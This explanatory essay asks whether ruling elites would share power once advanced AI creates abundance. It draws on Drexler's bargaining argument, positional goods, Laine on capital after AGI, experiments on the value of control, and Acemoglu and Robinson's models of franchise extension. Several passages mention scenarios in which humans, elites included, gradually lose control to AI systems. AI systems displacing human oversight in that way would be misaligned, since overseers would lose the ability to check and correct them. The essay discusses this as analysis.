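# Would Powerful Elites Give Up the Structures That Divide Humanity Once AI Can Solve Its Major Problems?

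## What would it mean for elites to give up power voluntarily?

In most societies, a small number of people hold power over the rest. Some govern states and command armies, some own the land and companies on which others depend, and a few now control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Economists, historians and political scientists have long studied why such people sometimes share power and why they often refuse. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, could change their choice by creating abundance, in which most material goods and services cost very little to produce. Nations and classes have fought over scarce things throughout history. If that scarcity ended, would those in power give up the institutions that keep humanity in competing groups?

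Two billionaires disagreed about a version of this question in July 2026. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, forecast in an interview with The Economist that money would not matter by 2036. He reasoned that people want money only for goods and services, so it loses its purpose once machines make more of both than anyone can consume. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reports that Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, modified the forecast, saying money won't matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg takes him to mean that producing abundance and distributing it fairly are separate problems. Fortune (2026) reported that at a forum in March, Khosla also called politics the biggest danger to AI adoption and pointed to a New York bill that would ban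 AI from giving medical or legal advice. Politics could therefore prevent shared abundance in two ways, since the powerful might keep the gains and voters might block the use of AI.

AI has so far advanced much faster than it has made goods abundant. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites figures from the research group METR showing that in February 2025 AI systems could complete tasks of about 15 minutes on their own. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They are less dependable on open-ended work that calls for judgement, and robots still do only a small part of the world's physical labour. None of this has made housing, food or medical care nearly free. *Scientific Background to the Sveriges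 Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) estimates that the poorest half of humanity owns only 2% of the world's wealth. Turning a solved problem into a cheap product requires mines, power stations, factories and permits, and somebody controls each of them.

### Elites and dividing structures

An elite is a small group whose control of the state, force, capital or advanced AI lets it decide what happens to many other people. Rulers of states make law and command police and soldiers. Owners of capital decide what gets built and who gets hired. A newer group controls advanced AI, chiefly the heads and directors of the companies that train the leading models, along with any officials who can direct or halt that work. They decide what the systems may do, for whom and at what price.

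Someone can have a high income without belonging to an elite in this sense. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Milanović and Gilman (2026) find that about 3% of Americans, some ten million people, are in all three of the top tenth by pay, the top tenth by income from capital and the top tenth overall. A surgeon with a good share portfolio may well be among them and still have no say in how laws are made or factories are run.

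The categories have long overlapped. Medieval monarchs also controlled a large fraction of their societies' economic resources, which helped them stay in power, as Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) point out in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*. Musk is a present-day example. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he holds more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX, which now develops AI as well as rockets. His money and influence helped return Donald Trump to the presidency, he briefly ran an effort to cut the federal bureaucracy, and Ukraine has used his satellites against Russia's invasion. In *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, the 2024 essay behind his July remark, Khosla thought it unlikely that any technology chief would own anything near a controlling interest, and he relied on boards and shareholders to keep such people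 in check. Musk's voting control makes that check weak at SpaceX. One elite can restrain another only while different people hold the two positions, as when a government taxes a company or a board dismisses its chief executive.

A dividing structure is an institution that sets groups against each other or shuts some of them out. The plainest example is rival armies, such as those of North and South Korea, which each keep a large force largely because the other does. Exclusive ownership shuts people out of decisions about something valuable. A member of the public can buy SpaceX shares, for example, but has no chance of outvoting Musk. Political rights can also be restricted, as when a constitution allows only men who own property to vote. Mobilised identity sets groups against each other, as when a party blames an ethnic minority for unemployment and people who used to think of themselves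 as colleagues begin to vote, and sometimes fight, as blocs.

These institutions can be useful. An army may deter an invader, and Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson treat secure property rights as a foundation of prosperity, provided that a broad part of the population enjoys them. Giving up power is also different from dismantling a structure that divides people. A general who hands the government to elected civilians gives up power, but the army still faces the same enemy across the border. Two dictators who put their forces under a joint command end a rivalry, but may strengthen their control at home.

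### Surrender, concession and loss

Suppose that a king signs a law giving an elected parliament control of the budget. If his army is loyal, his treasury full and the streets quiet, he surrenders power voluntarily, because he could have kept it with acceptable losses. If he signs to end a general strike that has closed the ports, he makes a concession, giving up some power because keeping all of it would bring greater losses. A king loses power through force if rebels take the palace, and through error if he calls a referendum that he wrongly expects to win.

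A king who gives up power voluntarily and one who concedes it under pressure may sign the same statute. The difference lies in what would have happened if the king had refused. Outsiders can seldom observe this, and the king has reason to misdescribe it, since historians will think better of him if he seems generous rather than afraid. Some cases are borderline, such as a dictator who resigns in exchange for a pension and immunity from prosecution, and so has in effect sold the office. A peaceful transfer also need not be voluntary, because a ruler may concede without violence when both sides can see who would win.

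### Giving away income and giving away control

A ruler whose AI-run mines, farms and factories need almost no workers could pay every adult $100,000 a year and build excellent hospitals, yet allow no vote, no independent court and no opposition press. His subjects would be richer than most people today, but they could not stop him from starting a war, leaving the country to his son, or cutting off payments to anyone who complains. He would be sharing his wealth without giving up any control, and because the payments depend on his goodwill, they would also buy him obedience.

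A milder version of this already exists in what political scientists call "rentier states", whose governments live more on outside income, such as oil revenue, than on their citizens' taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a state can distribute wealth to keep the loyalty of the army and other important groups, while citizens who pay no tax participate less in politics. Researchers still disagree about how general this pattern is.

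Plans for sharing the gains from AI mostly concern income. Musk told The Economist that governments should "issue people cheques" and that he would be fine with paying trillions in tax. But he defended his voting majority in SpaceX, saying it protects the long-term goal of a colony on Mars. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has proposed taxing companies and property to fund a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. *AI and the Transition Paradox*, a post by the philosopher Aksel Braanen Sterri on a University of Oxford ethics blog, describes this as giving everyone a stake in the AI economy. That stake would pay people a monthly sum but give them no vote in how the companies are run.

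Still, income can bring some control, because money can pay for lawyers, newspapers, political parties and long strikes. An income therefore transfers some power if the giver cannot withdraw it, but very little if he can stop it next month.

### Power in law and power in practice

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson distinguish between de jure and de facto political power. De jure power is what laws and offices confer, such as a vote or a seat in parliament. De facto power comes from what a group can do or withhold. Dockworkers who can't vote but can close a country's only port have de facto power without de jure power. The reverse is true of pensioners who can vote but have no labour to withdraw and no means of revolt.

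People can use leverage to gain formal power. According to the same economists, changes in the land market and the growth of Atlantic trade made landowners and merchants in seventeenth-century England rich enough to challenge the king. After the Civil War of 1642 and the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the law limited what a monarch could do. People who hold formal power can also use it to write rules that enrich themselves, which adds to their leverage.

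A large group has leverage only if its members act together, and the collective action problem can prevent that. Suppose 10,000 workers would each gain $1,000 from a successful strike, and striking costs each of them $100 in lost pay. They would all be better off if they all struck. But one worker's choice hardly changes the result, and a worker who stays on the job still gets the raise if the others win. If everyone reasons this way, no strike takes place. Medieval peasants sometimes overcame this problem and revolted, but Acemoglu and his co-authors concede that economists have no satisfactory theory of when groups manage to do so, which makes popular resistance very hard to forecast.

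Even two well-organised sides can fail to reach a bargain if neither can be held to its promises. For example, a ruling family might take 60 of a country's yearly output of 100, leaving 40 for everyone else. Independent courts and an elected parliament would encourage investment and raise output to 150. The citizens could offer the family 70 a year to accept the reform, leaving 80 for themselves. Both sides would gain, but the family should still refuse, because once parliament controls the budget, nothing forces the citizens to keep paying. The family could instead keep power and promise to take no more than 70 if the citizens invest. But once output reached 150, it could take 110, and the citizens, expecting this, would not invest.

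Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained why it gave Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson the 2024 economics prize, it put both halves of this problem at the centre of their work on why bad institutions last. The deal in the example would fail even if every figure were a hundred times larger, because abundance doesn't give the parties a way to enforce a promise.

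### Four expectations

Sterri thinks it is easy to say what could replace wages as a source of income and meaning, but hard to say how a society would get there. Optimists think abundance would make getting there easy too. Sterri finds their view in the psychologist Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, which says that countries spend more on schools, health care and social insurance as they grow richer. On this view, elites would share out of noblesse oblige, the belief that privilege carries duties, or because the public demanded it. The engineer Eric Drexler's version relies less on virtue. He argues that if there is enough wealth, a secure share of it is better than a fight over all of it.

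Sterri thinks it more plausible that elites share only when they must. In his account, workers won welfare states and shorter hours because they could stop production, because full employment gave them bargaining power, and because the Russian Revolution of 1917 had frightened governments. Formal models in which rulers extend the vote to prevent a revolt support a similar view. From this he derives a "transition paradox": the more workers AI replaces, the harder it becomes to build the institutions that would look after them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a related danger the intelligence curse. Sterri's history is a sketch, and it omits reforms that elites may have wanted for their own reasons. His later work also treats resistance as more feasible. *Automation and Its Discontents*, which he wrote with a co-author, argues that mass job losses could mobilise labour movements worldwide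 and build pressure for a ban on risky AI development, though this would have to happen while withholding labour still gave workers leverage.

Others expect existing institutions to adapt. In *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*, a 2026 newspaper article, Khosla argues that the change requires no new institutions, only replacing a 1950s tax code with one for the 2030s. He writes that capitalism operates by permission of democracy and that voters stand to benefit. In a policy paper that April, OpenAI called for broader reform, on a scale it compared to the Progressive Era and the New Deal (Fortune, 2026). The New Deal is an awkward precedent because American workers in the 1930s could still shut down a factory. Khosla's argument depends on votes remaining effective after workers lose that leverage, and Sterri sees no guarantee that democracy would survive once ordinary people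 had no power except their votes.

The last expectation is that human elites will lose control as well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people steer governments and markets partly through voting and consumer choice, and partly because those systems have needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, politicians may keep signing laws that AI systems drafted, on advice that nobody can properly check. Leaders who resist would lose out to rivals who don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, likewise describes people losing control through a series of small decisions that each seem sensible and save time or money. Musk, who also predicts abundance, expects humans to no longer be in control within ten years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). An elite that lost power this way would have done so by mistake, without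 ever choosing to give it up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes gradual scenarios of this kind, which assume that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines.

Part of this disagreement is about the technology rather than elites. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on AI into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else, so no outside rival could then force it to make concessions. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity, including its elites, loses control of the technology. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of the work without fundamentally changing civilisation, and people stay in the economy at least as owners and consumers, so taxes, elections and shareholdings would still be worth bargaining over.

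## Would abundance remove the reasons to compete?

Eric Drexler bases his case for preferring a secure share to a fight over everything on how much each side stands to gain or lose. He made the case in London in 2018, in a talk to followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He returned to it in 2024 in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay for his newsletter, AI Prospects. The title refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

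### A thousand times as much

The argument starts with two actors, who might be states, companies or individuals, each holding 0.5 of a fixed total of 1. One can gain only if the other loses. If the total grows to 1.5, both can gain, but one can still ruin the other by taking 90%, which leaves its rival with 0.15, less than a third of what it had before. If the total grows to 1,000 and one actor takes 90%, the other still gets 100, which is 200 times its original holding. In the talk, Drexler imagined billionaires who remain on top and build starships, while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

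He then brings in diminishing returns. An extra $1,000 matters more to a poor family than to a millionaire, and economists often express this with a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. If the total grows a thousandfold, an actor whose equal share rises from 0.5 to 500 gains ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Taking 90% of the total instead, or 900, adds only another ln 1.8, or about 0.59, so almost all the benefit comes from the expansion itself. If the total grows by only 50%, an equal share adds about 0.41 and taking 90% adds a further 0.59, so the actor would gain more from taking the larger share than from the growth.

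In the last step of his argument, Drexler told his audience that "greed brings risk." An actor who tries to take nearly everything gives the others a reason to resist, and the fight may destroy what they are fighting over. Since an actor has little to gain from greed and could lose a huge amount, he concludes that each actor should aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

This last step matters more than the diminishing returns. On a logarithmic scale, moving from 50% to 90% of the total adds 0.59 whether the total is 1 or 1,000, because only the ratio between the two holdings counts. A larger total therefore leaves that gain unchanged, and can make trying to take a larger share less attractive only by making failure worse.

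Suppose a failed grab leaves the actor with 10% and the rival with 90%. Falling from 50% to 10% lowers the actor's utility by ln 5, or about 1.61. If *p* is the chance of failure and success adds 0.59, a grab raises expected utility when 0.59 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1.61 × *p*, which is true for *p* up to about 27%. This threshold doesn't depend on the total, so it is the same before and after the expansion. Suppose instead that a failed grab wrecks the expansion and leaves the actor with its original 0.5 units. With 1,000 units at stake, failure then lowers utility by 6.9, and a grab raises expected utility only if the chance of failure is below about 8%.

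Abundance therefore favours peace when conflict would destroy the gains. Two countries that depend on the same network of AI-run factories have good reason to avoid a war that would destroy it. They have much less reason if one of them could seize the factories intact, for instance by taking over the software that runs them.

Drexler acknowledges in a footnote that the logarithm does not quite express what he means. He compares a person who could go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 with one who will receive either $100 million or $200 million. A logarithmic scale treats the two doublings as equal, yet most people would care far more about the first. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on a person's situation when judging it. His argument therefore requires leaders to face what is in effect one decision about an enormous expansion, because they would see a series of small decisions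 differently.

That is a demanding condition. At 3.5% a year, Drexler's figure for typical world growth, a thousandfold expansion takes about 200 years. AI might shorten this greatly, but the growth could still arrive in stages, such as seventeen successive expansions of 50%, which together multiply the total almost a thousandfold. At each stage, an actor who would lose only that stage's growth by failing could accept a 59% chance of failure. Leaders would have to foresee the whole expansion and believe in it. In 2018 Drexler thought that no serious policy discussion could start from such an assumption, and he proposed that unofficial groups draft agreements for use once events had changed people's minds.

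### Wants without a limit

People also differ in how much is enough for them. Someone who has no use for more than 100 units gains nothing by going from 500 to 900, so any risk should deter that person. Drexler points out that some wants have such a limit, and that one person can use software or a medical discovery without leaving less for anyone else.

Other aims have no stopping point. A person who wants to settle as many planets as possible can do roughly twice as much with twice the resources, and so can a philanthropist who wants to help as many strangers as possible. Economists call such preferences linear, because each additional unit is worth as much as the one before. For an actor with linear preferences, going from 500 to 900 is a gain of 400 units and falling back to 0.5 is a loss of 499.5, so the grab is worth attempting with up to a 44% chance of failure.

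The table gives the highest chance of failure at which trying to take 90% still pays on average, compared with accepting half.

| What a failed grab leaves | Logarithmic, total of 1.5 | Logarithmic, total of 1,000 | Linear, total of 1.5 | Linear, total of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the total | 27% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| The original 0.5 | 59% | 8% | 71% | 44% |

Even with linear preferences, a larger expansion discourages a grab that would destroy it, but much less strongly. Boundless aims are probably more common among elites than in the general population. A founder who wanted only a comfortable life could have retired after the first hundred million dollars. Musk, who wants a colony on Mars, doesn't seem to have a limited appetite for resources. Boundless aims don't always conflict. Two philanthropists who agree on what is good could pool their money, but two people with different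 visions for the same planet can't both have their way.

### What more production cannot supply

In Drexler's example, only the amount each actor has matters, but many people also care how much they have compared with others. In 1976, the economist Fred Hirsch described positional goods, which people value for the rank they give, so that more for one person means less for another. Only one house can be the highest on a hill, even if robots could build a large house for every family in the city.

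In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the Cornell economist Robert Frank argues that competition for rank causes envy and also imposes large economic costs on people who cannot easily avoid them. For example, when some families bid up house prices near the best school, others must pay more or send their children elsewhere. Frank suggests taxing such competition much as governments charge companies for pollution.

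Frank (2005) also suggests why people care about rank. He points out that even in the worst famines of early human societies there was some food, and people with relatively large holdings ate while others starved. Those who cared most about their relative position would therefore have been more likely to survive and have children. This is plausible, but it concerns the distant past and no one has observed it. If this explanation is right, abundance would remove the danger that once made rank so important, but people would still care about rank.

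Surveys give some idea of how much people care about being ahead of others. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the world in which they were poorer but ahead. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, used the same approach in France and got mostly similar results.

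People care more about their relative position in some goods than in others. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* includes a Swedish survey in which people cared a great deal about their position in income and cars, but less about their position in leisure or car safety. However, *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* (Greene and Nelson, 2007) found that answers depended on how a survey was structured and on how much respondents knew. The choices were also hypothetical, so respondents lost no money by choosing a world where they were poorer but ahead of others. The surveys are therefore weaker evidence of how much people would pay to be ahead than of the differences between goods.

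The worked example changes if the actor also cares about rank. Suppose it gives equal weight to the logarithm of its own holding and the logarithm of the ratio of its holding to its rival's. Taking 900 and leaving the rival with 100 now adds ln 9, about 2.2, to the earlier gain of 0.59. If failure would return both sides to 0.5, the actor can accept a chance of failure of up to 29%, compared with 8% when it cared only about its own holding. An actor that cared only about the ratio would try at any odds, because a failed grab would leave the two sides level, just as sharing would.

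In the AI Prospects essay, Drexler replies that a vast increase in resources partly eases the problem, because very unequal fortunes could exist alongside high living standards for all. This may well reassure a billionaire whose main fear is losing a place at the top. It is less reassuring to two governments that each want to be the world's leading power, since only one of them can be. Drexler writes that the value people put on power over others "remains problematic". He also treats competition for resources as just one cause of war, and groups can become hostile without any shortage.

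Several things would stay scarce even if most goods cost almost nothing. Nobody can duplicate particular places, such as Jerusalem or the Manhattan shoreline. Energy could become far more plentiful, and Drexler considers it physically realistic to capture power on the scale of the whole solar system. But the supply at any moment would still be limited, and an actor competing to run the most AI systems could use all of it. Influence is more strictly scarce, because a country has only one head of state, and a faction that decides whether the country goes to war excludes the others from that decision.

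### What wealth would buy

A rich person might give up a second planet's worth of goods but keep their wealth for the influence it brings. Rudolf Laine (writing as L Rudolf L, 2024) argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that wealth would bring more influence after AI replaces human labour than it does today. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly what this text calls advanced AI. Laine uses "capital" to mean factories, data centres and software, and the money to pay for them.

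Laine argues that it is surprisingly hard to buy talent at present, because investors often can't tell who the best people are, and the best people tend to have aims of their own. His example is Blue Origin, which Jeff Bezos founded two years before Musk founded SpaceX. Laine believes Blue Origin had much more money than SpaceX for most of its history, yet it fell far behind. One commenter disputes this and says that SpaceX never had less money than its rival, but the general point does not depend on this case. With AI, a company that finds an AI that is an excellent researcher could run thousands of copies of it, each of which would cost less than a person and work on whatever the company chose.

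Owners could then turn money into results without persuading anyone to join them. People without capital would lose the main way outsiders have risen, by doing something valuable that the rich could not simply buy. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, notes that about 60% of all income has long gone to wages, despite the automation since the Industrial Revolution. The rest goes to the owners of land, machines and companies. If the wage share collapsed, whoever owned capital at that moment might keep a permanent advantage.

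Laine does not expect this to cause poverty. He calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1% of it could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. In his best case, the world resembles a richer, more static and more unequal Norway, where everybody lives well but people without capital have almost no chance of changing anything beyond their own circle.

Readers disagreed in the comments on his essay. One asked what a person could do with a whole planet that they could not do with half of one, and answered "Not that much." Another replied that twice the resources might buy a life twice as long. A third expected money to buy greater intelligence, health and energy, which would make money far more valuable than it is now. This disagreement partly reflects the difference between logarithmic and linear preferences. But if wealth could make its owners cleverer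 than everyone else, even people with modest tastes would have reason to fear falling behind.

Other readers doubted that today's owners would stay in charge. One thought existing governments would control most resources, at least initially, so private fortunes would matter less. Another said that Roman emperors, medieval lords and Gilded Age industrialists had all believed their position was permanent until new technology proved them wrong. Laine answered that many readers had taken the essay as advice about saving money or a complaint about inequality between people. His main concern was that the powerful would have less reason to care about anyone else, which could apply to a government as well as a billionaire.

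Two later replies go further. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, expects AI to lead either to annihilation or to abundance for all, with only a "tiny shoreline of possibilities that end in oligarch capture" in between. That is a judgement about probabilities, and readers who have less faith in the altruism of the rich will think oligarch capture more likely. *On Owning Galaxies* treats the belief that OpenAI shares will one day be exchangeable for moons as a failure of imagination, because today's property rights may not survive advanced AI. If they don't, a share certificate would protect its owner only as long as somebody was willing to enforce it. Owners who expected this would have a reason to want control of the courts, the police or the AI systems, and would be less willing to share power.

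### Control for its own sake

Control is useful because of what it brings, but some people may also want it for its own sake. The economists Fehr, Herz and Wilkening tested this in *The Lure of Authority* (2013), using laboratory experiments with 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. In the main game, a "principal" and an "agent" had to choose one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one paid the principal 40 points, another paid the agent 40, and the other 33 paid nothing.

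The principal began with the right to choose the card but could hand that right to the agent. Both players then decided how much effort to put into identifying the hidden cards. More effort gave a better chance of success but used up more points. The player without the right to choose could only recommend a card.

In two versions of the game, the agent's favourite card also earned the principal 35 points, only 5 fewer than the principal's own favourite. To earn as much as possible, principals should have handed over control every time, because the agent would then search harder, the principal could save effort, and the agent's preferred choice would earn the principal almost as much. Yet principals gave up control in only 35.5% of rounds in one version and 42.7% in the other. Those who gave it up earned 30% and 45% more, respectively, than those who kept it.

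Misjudgement does not explain much of this. Based on the principals' own forecasts of how hard the agents would work, giving up control would have paid in 68% of the cases in one version and 92% in the other. Practice helped only a little. In a 50-round game with larger rewards for delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time over the last 25 rounds.

Fehr and colleagues traced much of the reluctance to a dislike of being overruled. Principals who had handed over control, found their best card and then watched the agent pick a different one were less likely to delegate again. In a version where principals who gave up control could neither search nor recommend, and so could not be overruled, they delegated 67.1% of the time. They delegated 41.3% of the time in a comparable version where agents could overrule them, even though delegating paid better there. The researchers think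 the principals wanted to avoid regret, since a principal who has found the best card knows she would have got it if she had kept control. A king who accepts an elected parliament faces the same discomfort whenever it votes for something he would have refused.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed a more direct measure. Participants first stated the least favorable terms they would accept for letting another person decide. These terms implied two gambles over money, one from keeping control and one from giving it up. Participants later put a price on the same gambles with no decision attached. Most priced the gamble from giving up control higher, which meant that they had earlier sacrificed money to decide for themselves.

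Students playing for about 35 dollars are very different from presidents and chief executives. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared how ordinary people and elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, had responded to 162 experimental treatments. After a correction for chance findings, the two groups responded differently in only 12% of cases. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result survived many checks but had a weakness. Only 28 treatments had a clear effect on ordinary people, and only 30 had one on elites. If a treatment affects neither group, their responses will look alike even if the groups differ in other ways.

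Ordinary people and elites responded differently to 43% of the treatments that did affect ordinary people, and to 63% of those that affected elites. These higher figures may exaggerate the gap, because selecting treatments with a strong effect on one group tends to pick out cases where the other group responded less. The comparison therefore gives only weak support for treating students as stand-ins for rulers. Results from students may well understate rulers' desire for control in particular, because the experimenters assigned the role of principal at random, whereas most presidents and founders spent years trying to get into a position of command.

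The diminishing returns in Drexler's argument may also make control easier to keep. Suppose a ruler has 500 units and could have 900 by sharing power, because independent courts and a free press would make the economy more productive. On the logarithmic scale, he would lose only 0.59 by refusing, the same small difference that is supposed to make greed pointless in Drexler's argument. A ruler who turns down reform in a poor country may have to go without a modern army or a palace, but in a very rich country he would hardly notice the loss, so even a mild preference for being in charge could make him refuse.

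## Why would a ruling group ever share power?

Rulers sometimes accept reforms they dislike. Rich landowners dominated Britain's parliament in the early nineteenth century, and most of them did not want the poor to vote on their taxes. Yet parliament widened the franchise, or right to vote, in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Acemoglu and Robinson proposed what has become the standard explanation in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argue that European elites conceded the vote because they feared revolution and because the poor would not have believed any weaker promise.

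### A threat that comes and goes

The model has a rich elite, which at first holds all the formal power, and a poorer majority. Revolt is usually hopeless because the majority is unorganised and the army is loyal, but a lost war or a failed harvest can change that for a while. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) gives recessions a special role, since people who are already earning little lose less by revolting.

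Each year, everyone first learns whether a revolt is possible. The elite then either extends the vote or keeps power and decides how much of its income to give away. After that, the majority decides whether to revolt. In the original version, a revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy, and the elite loses everything. If the elite extends the vote, the majority sets taxes from then on, and the elite cannot take the vote back.

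The elite would rather give the majority money than share power, because it can stop the payments once the danger has passed, whereas voters could tax it every year. The majority foresees this, so it doubts any promise of future payments. The vote solves this commitment problem by giving the decision to people who want the payments to continue. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on dictatorship and democracy, quote J. R. Stephens, a campaigner for workers' votes who in 1839 called suffrage "a knife and fork question". Workers strong enough to win the vote could have demanded food directly, but they would have received it only while they stayed strong.

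An elite that could make binding promises would have no such reason to share power. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences shows, in a simplified version of the model, that such an elite would never extend the vote, because it could always strike a bargain that left it richer than democracy would. A reliable way to enforce promises could therefore help an elite stay in power.

### A worked example

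Suppose a country's income is 100 units a year, and the elite receives 60 and the citizens 40. A revolution would permanently halve this income and give the remaining 50 units to the citizens. People value a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit today, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9. An income of 1 unit every year, starting now, is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 units today.

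Living under the elite without transfers is worth 400 to the citizens, and a revolution is worth 500. They will therefore revolt when they can, unless they expect transfers worth at least 100, which is equivalent to an extra 10 each year.

The elite can pay at most its whole income of 60 in any one year. That leaves a gap of 40, so the citizens must consider how likely they are to be paid again. They know the elite will pay only when it is in danger. If each later year is dangerous with probability *q*, a payment of 60 in every dangerous year is worth 60 × (1 + 9*q*). This reaches 100 when *q* is about 7.4%, or roughly one year in fourteen.

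If the threat recurs more often than that, the elite can prevent a revolution by paying the citizens whenever they threaten one. With a 50% chance of a threat each year, it needs to pay only about 18 units each time. If the threat is rarer, the elite must share formal power or use force. A steady 10 units a year would satisfy the citizens and leave the elite with 50, but nobody would believe that the elite would keep paying in years without a threat. If the elite extends the vote and the citizens then take 20 units a year, the elite keeps 40 units a year, worth 400 in total, whereas a revolution would have left it with nothing.

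The cut-off depends heavily on the details, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Extra income citizens need each year | Most the elite can pay in one year | Lowest yearly chance of a new threat at which payments are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 60 | 7.4% |
| A revolution destroys 40% instead of half | 20 | 60 | 26% |
| The elite receives 80 and the citizens 20 | 30 | 80 | 31% |
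| The state can collect only 20 a year from the elite | 10 | 20 | 44% |

Multiplying every income would change none of these results, as with the ruling family's failed bargain. But abundance could make the elite safer, because citizens who already live well may not want to risk their lives to raise their incomes by a quarter.

The example also suggests that a constantly strong opposition may get money instead of power. Germany had Europe's largest left-wing party in the late nineteenth century, and its government created a welfare state in the 1880s. Yet parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled how people voted in the countryside. Britain and France had weaker labour movements but extended political rights further. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that German workers could rely on the payments because the threat that had produced them never went away. They make a similar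 argument about South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments redistributed land around 1950 because they feared communism. Both countries then became fairly equal but did not democratise until decades later.

The cut-off is less sharp than it looks. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) amended the proposition behind it, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the amendment. One difficulty is that the elite may be able to stall. Suppose the yearly chance of danger is 5%, and the citizens expect to get the vote in the next crisis. A payment of 60 now, together with the expected vote, is worth about 522 to them, more than the 500 from revolt, so they accept it. But if the elite stalls every time, the citizens have no reason to expect the vote, and the payment no longer satisfies them. The elite might therefore give way in one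 crisis and stall in another. In this example, stalling is certain to fail only when the chance of danger is below about 2.8%.

A reputation for keeping promises would help the elite too. In an appendix to the 2000 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson consider an elite that pays citizens a little even in quiet years, because it knows they will insist on the vote in the next crisis if it stops. If democracy would cost the elite 20 units a year, this arrangement can last as long as the yearly chance of a crisis is at least about 3%. If crises are rarer, the next one is too distant to make the elite keep paying.

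### Repression and reversal

In the original model, the elite cannot fight back. Acemoglu and Robinson added repression in their 2006 book, noting that South Africa's white government kept power by force for decades. A failed crackdown, however, may end in the revolution it was meant to prevent. If the yearly chance of danger is again 5% and voters would take 20 units a year, an elite that cares only about its average income would prefer a crackdown to democracy as long as the chance of failure was below about 26%. If each crackdown also cost half a year of the elite's income, the limit would be about 21%. An elite that dreaded ruin would accept less risk.

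Greater inequality gives citizens a stronger reason to revolt and the elite a stronger reason to fight democracy. In the more unequal country in the table, a revolution would give citizens 30 more units a year, and democracy would have to give them at least as much. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect democracy to emerge most often at middling levels of inequality. They also expect landowners to resist harder than industrialists, because land is easy to tax and hard to destroy in a riot, whereas a factory owner needs workers who will cooperate.

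Even the vote is an imperfect guarantee. In Argentina, all men could effectively vote from 1912, but the army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. In the model, an elite supports a coup for much the same reason that citizens demand the vote. The elite is strong for the moment and does not trust the other side to keep taxes low later. Democracy usually becomes harder to reverse with time, because the parties and trade unions that form under it have a lot to lose.

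An elite can also keep its actual leverage after losing formal power. After the American Civil War, former slaves in the South gained the vote, but planters preserved much of the old labour system through intimidation, violence and limits on workers' movement. Planters later took the vote away from many former slaves. Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) describes how wealth and power can reinforce each other until one group's position is locked in.

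### Other reasons to extend the vote

Scholars disagree about how much the threat of revolution mattered in Britain. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said that its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson treat this as evidence for their theory. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey and make errors in presenting the evidence. In broader counts, such as the political scientist Daniel Treisman's, popular mobilisation preceded most democratisations, but this does not prove that it changed the elite's mind.

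Elites might also have shared power because their values changed. Acemoglu and Robinson accept this explanation for women's suffrage in Britain, which they did not expect to shift much income from rich to poor. They doubt that it explains why poor men got the vote, because Enlightenment ideas about equality had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Sweden and Germany democratised long after Britain and France had begun to.

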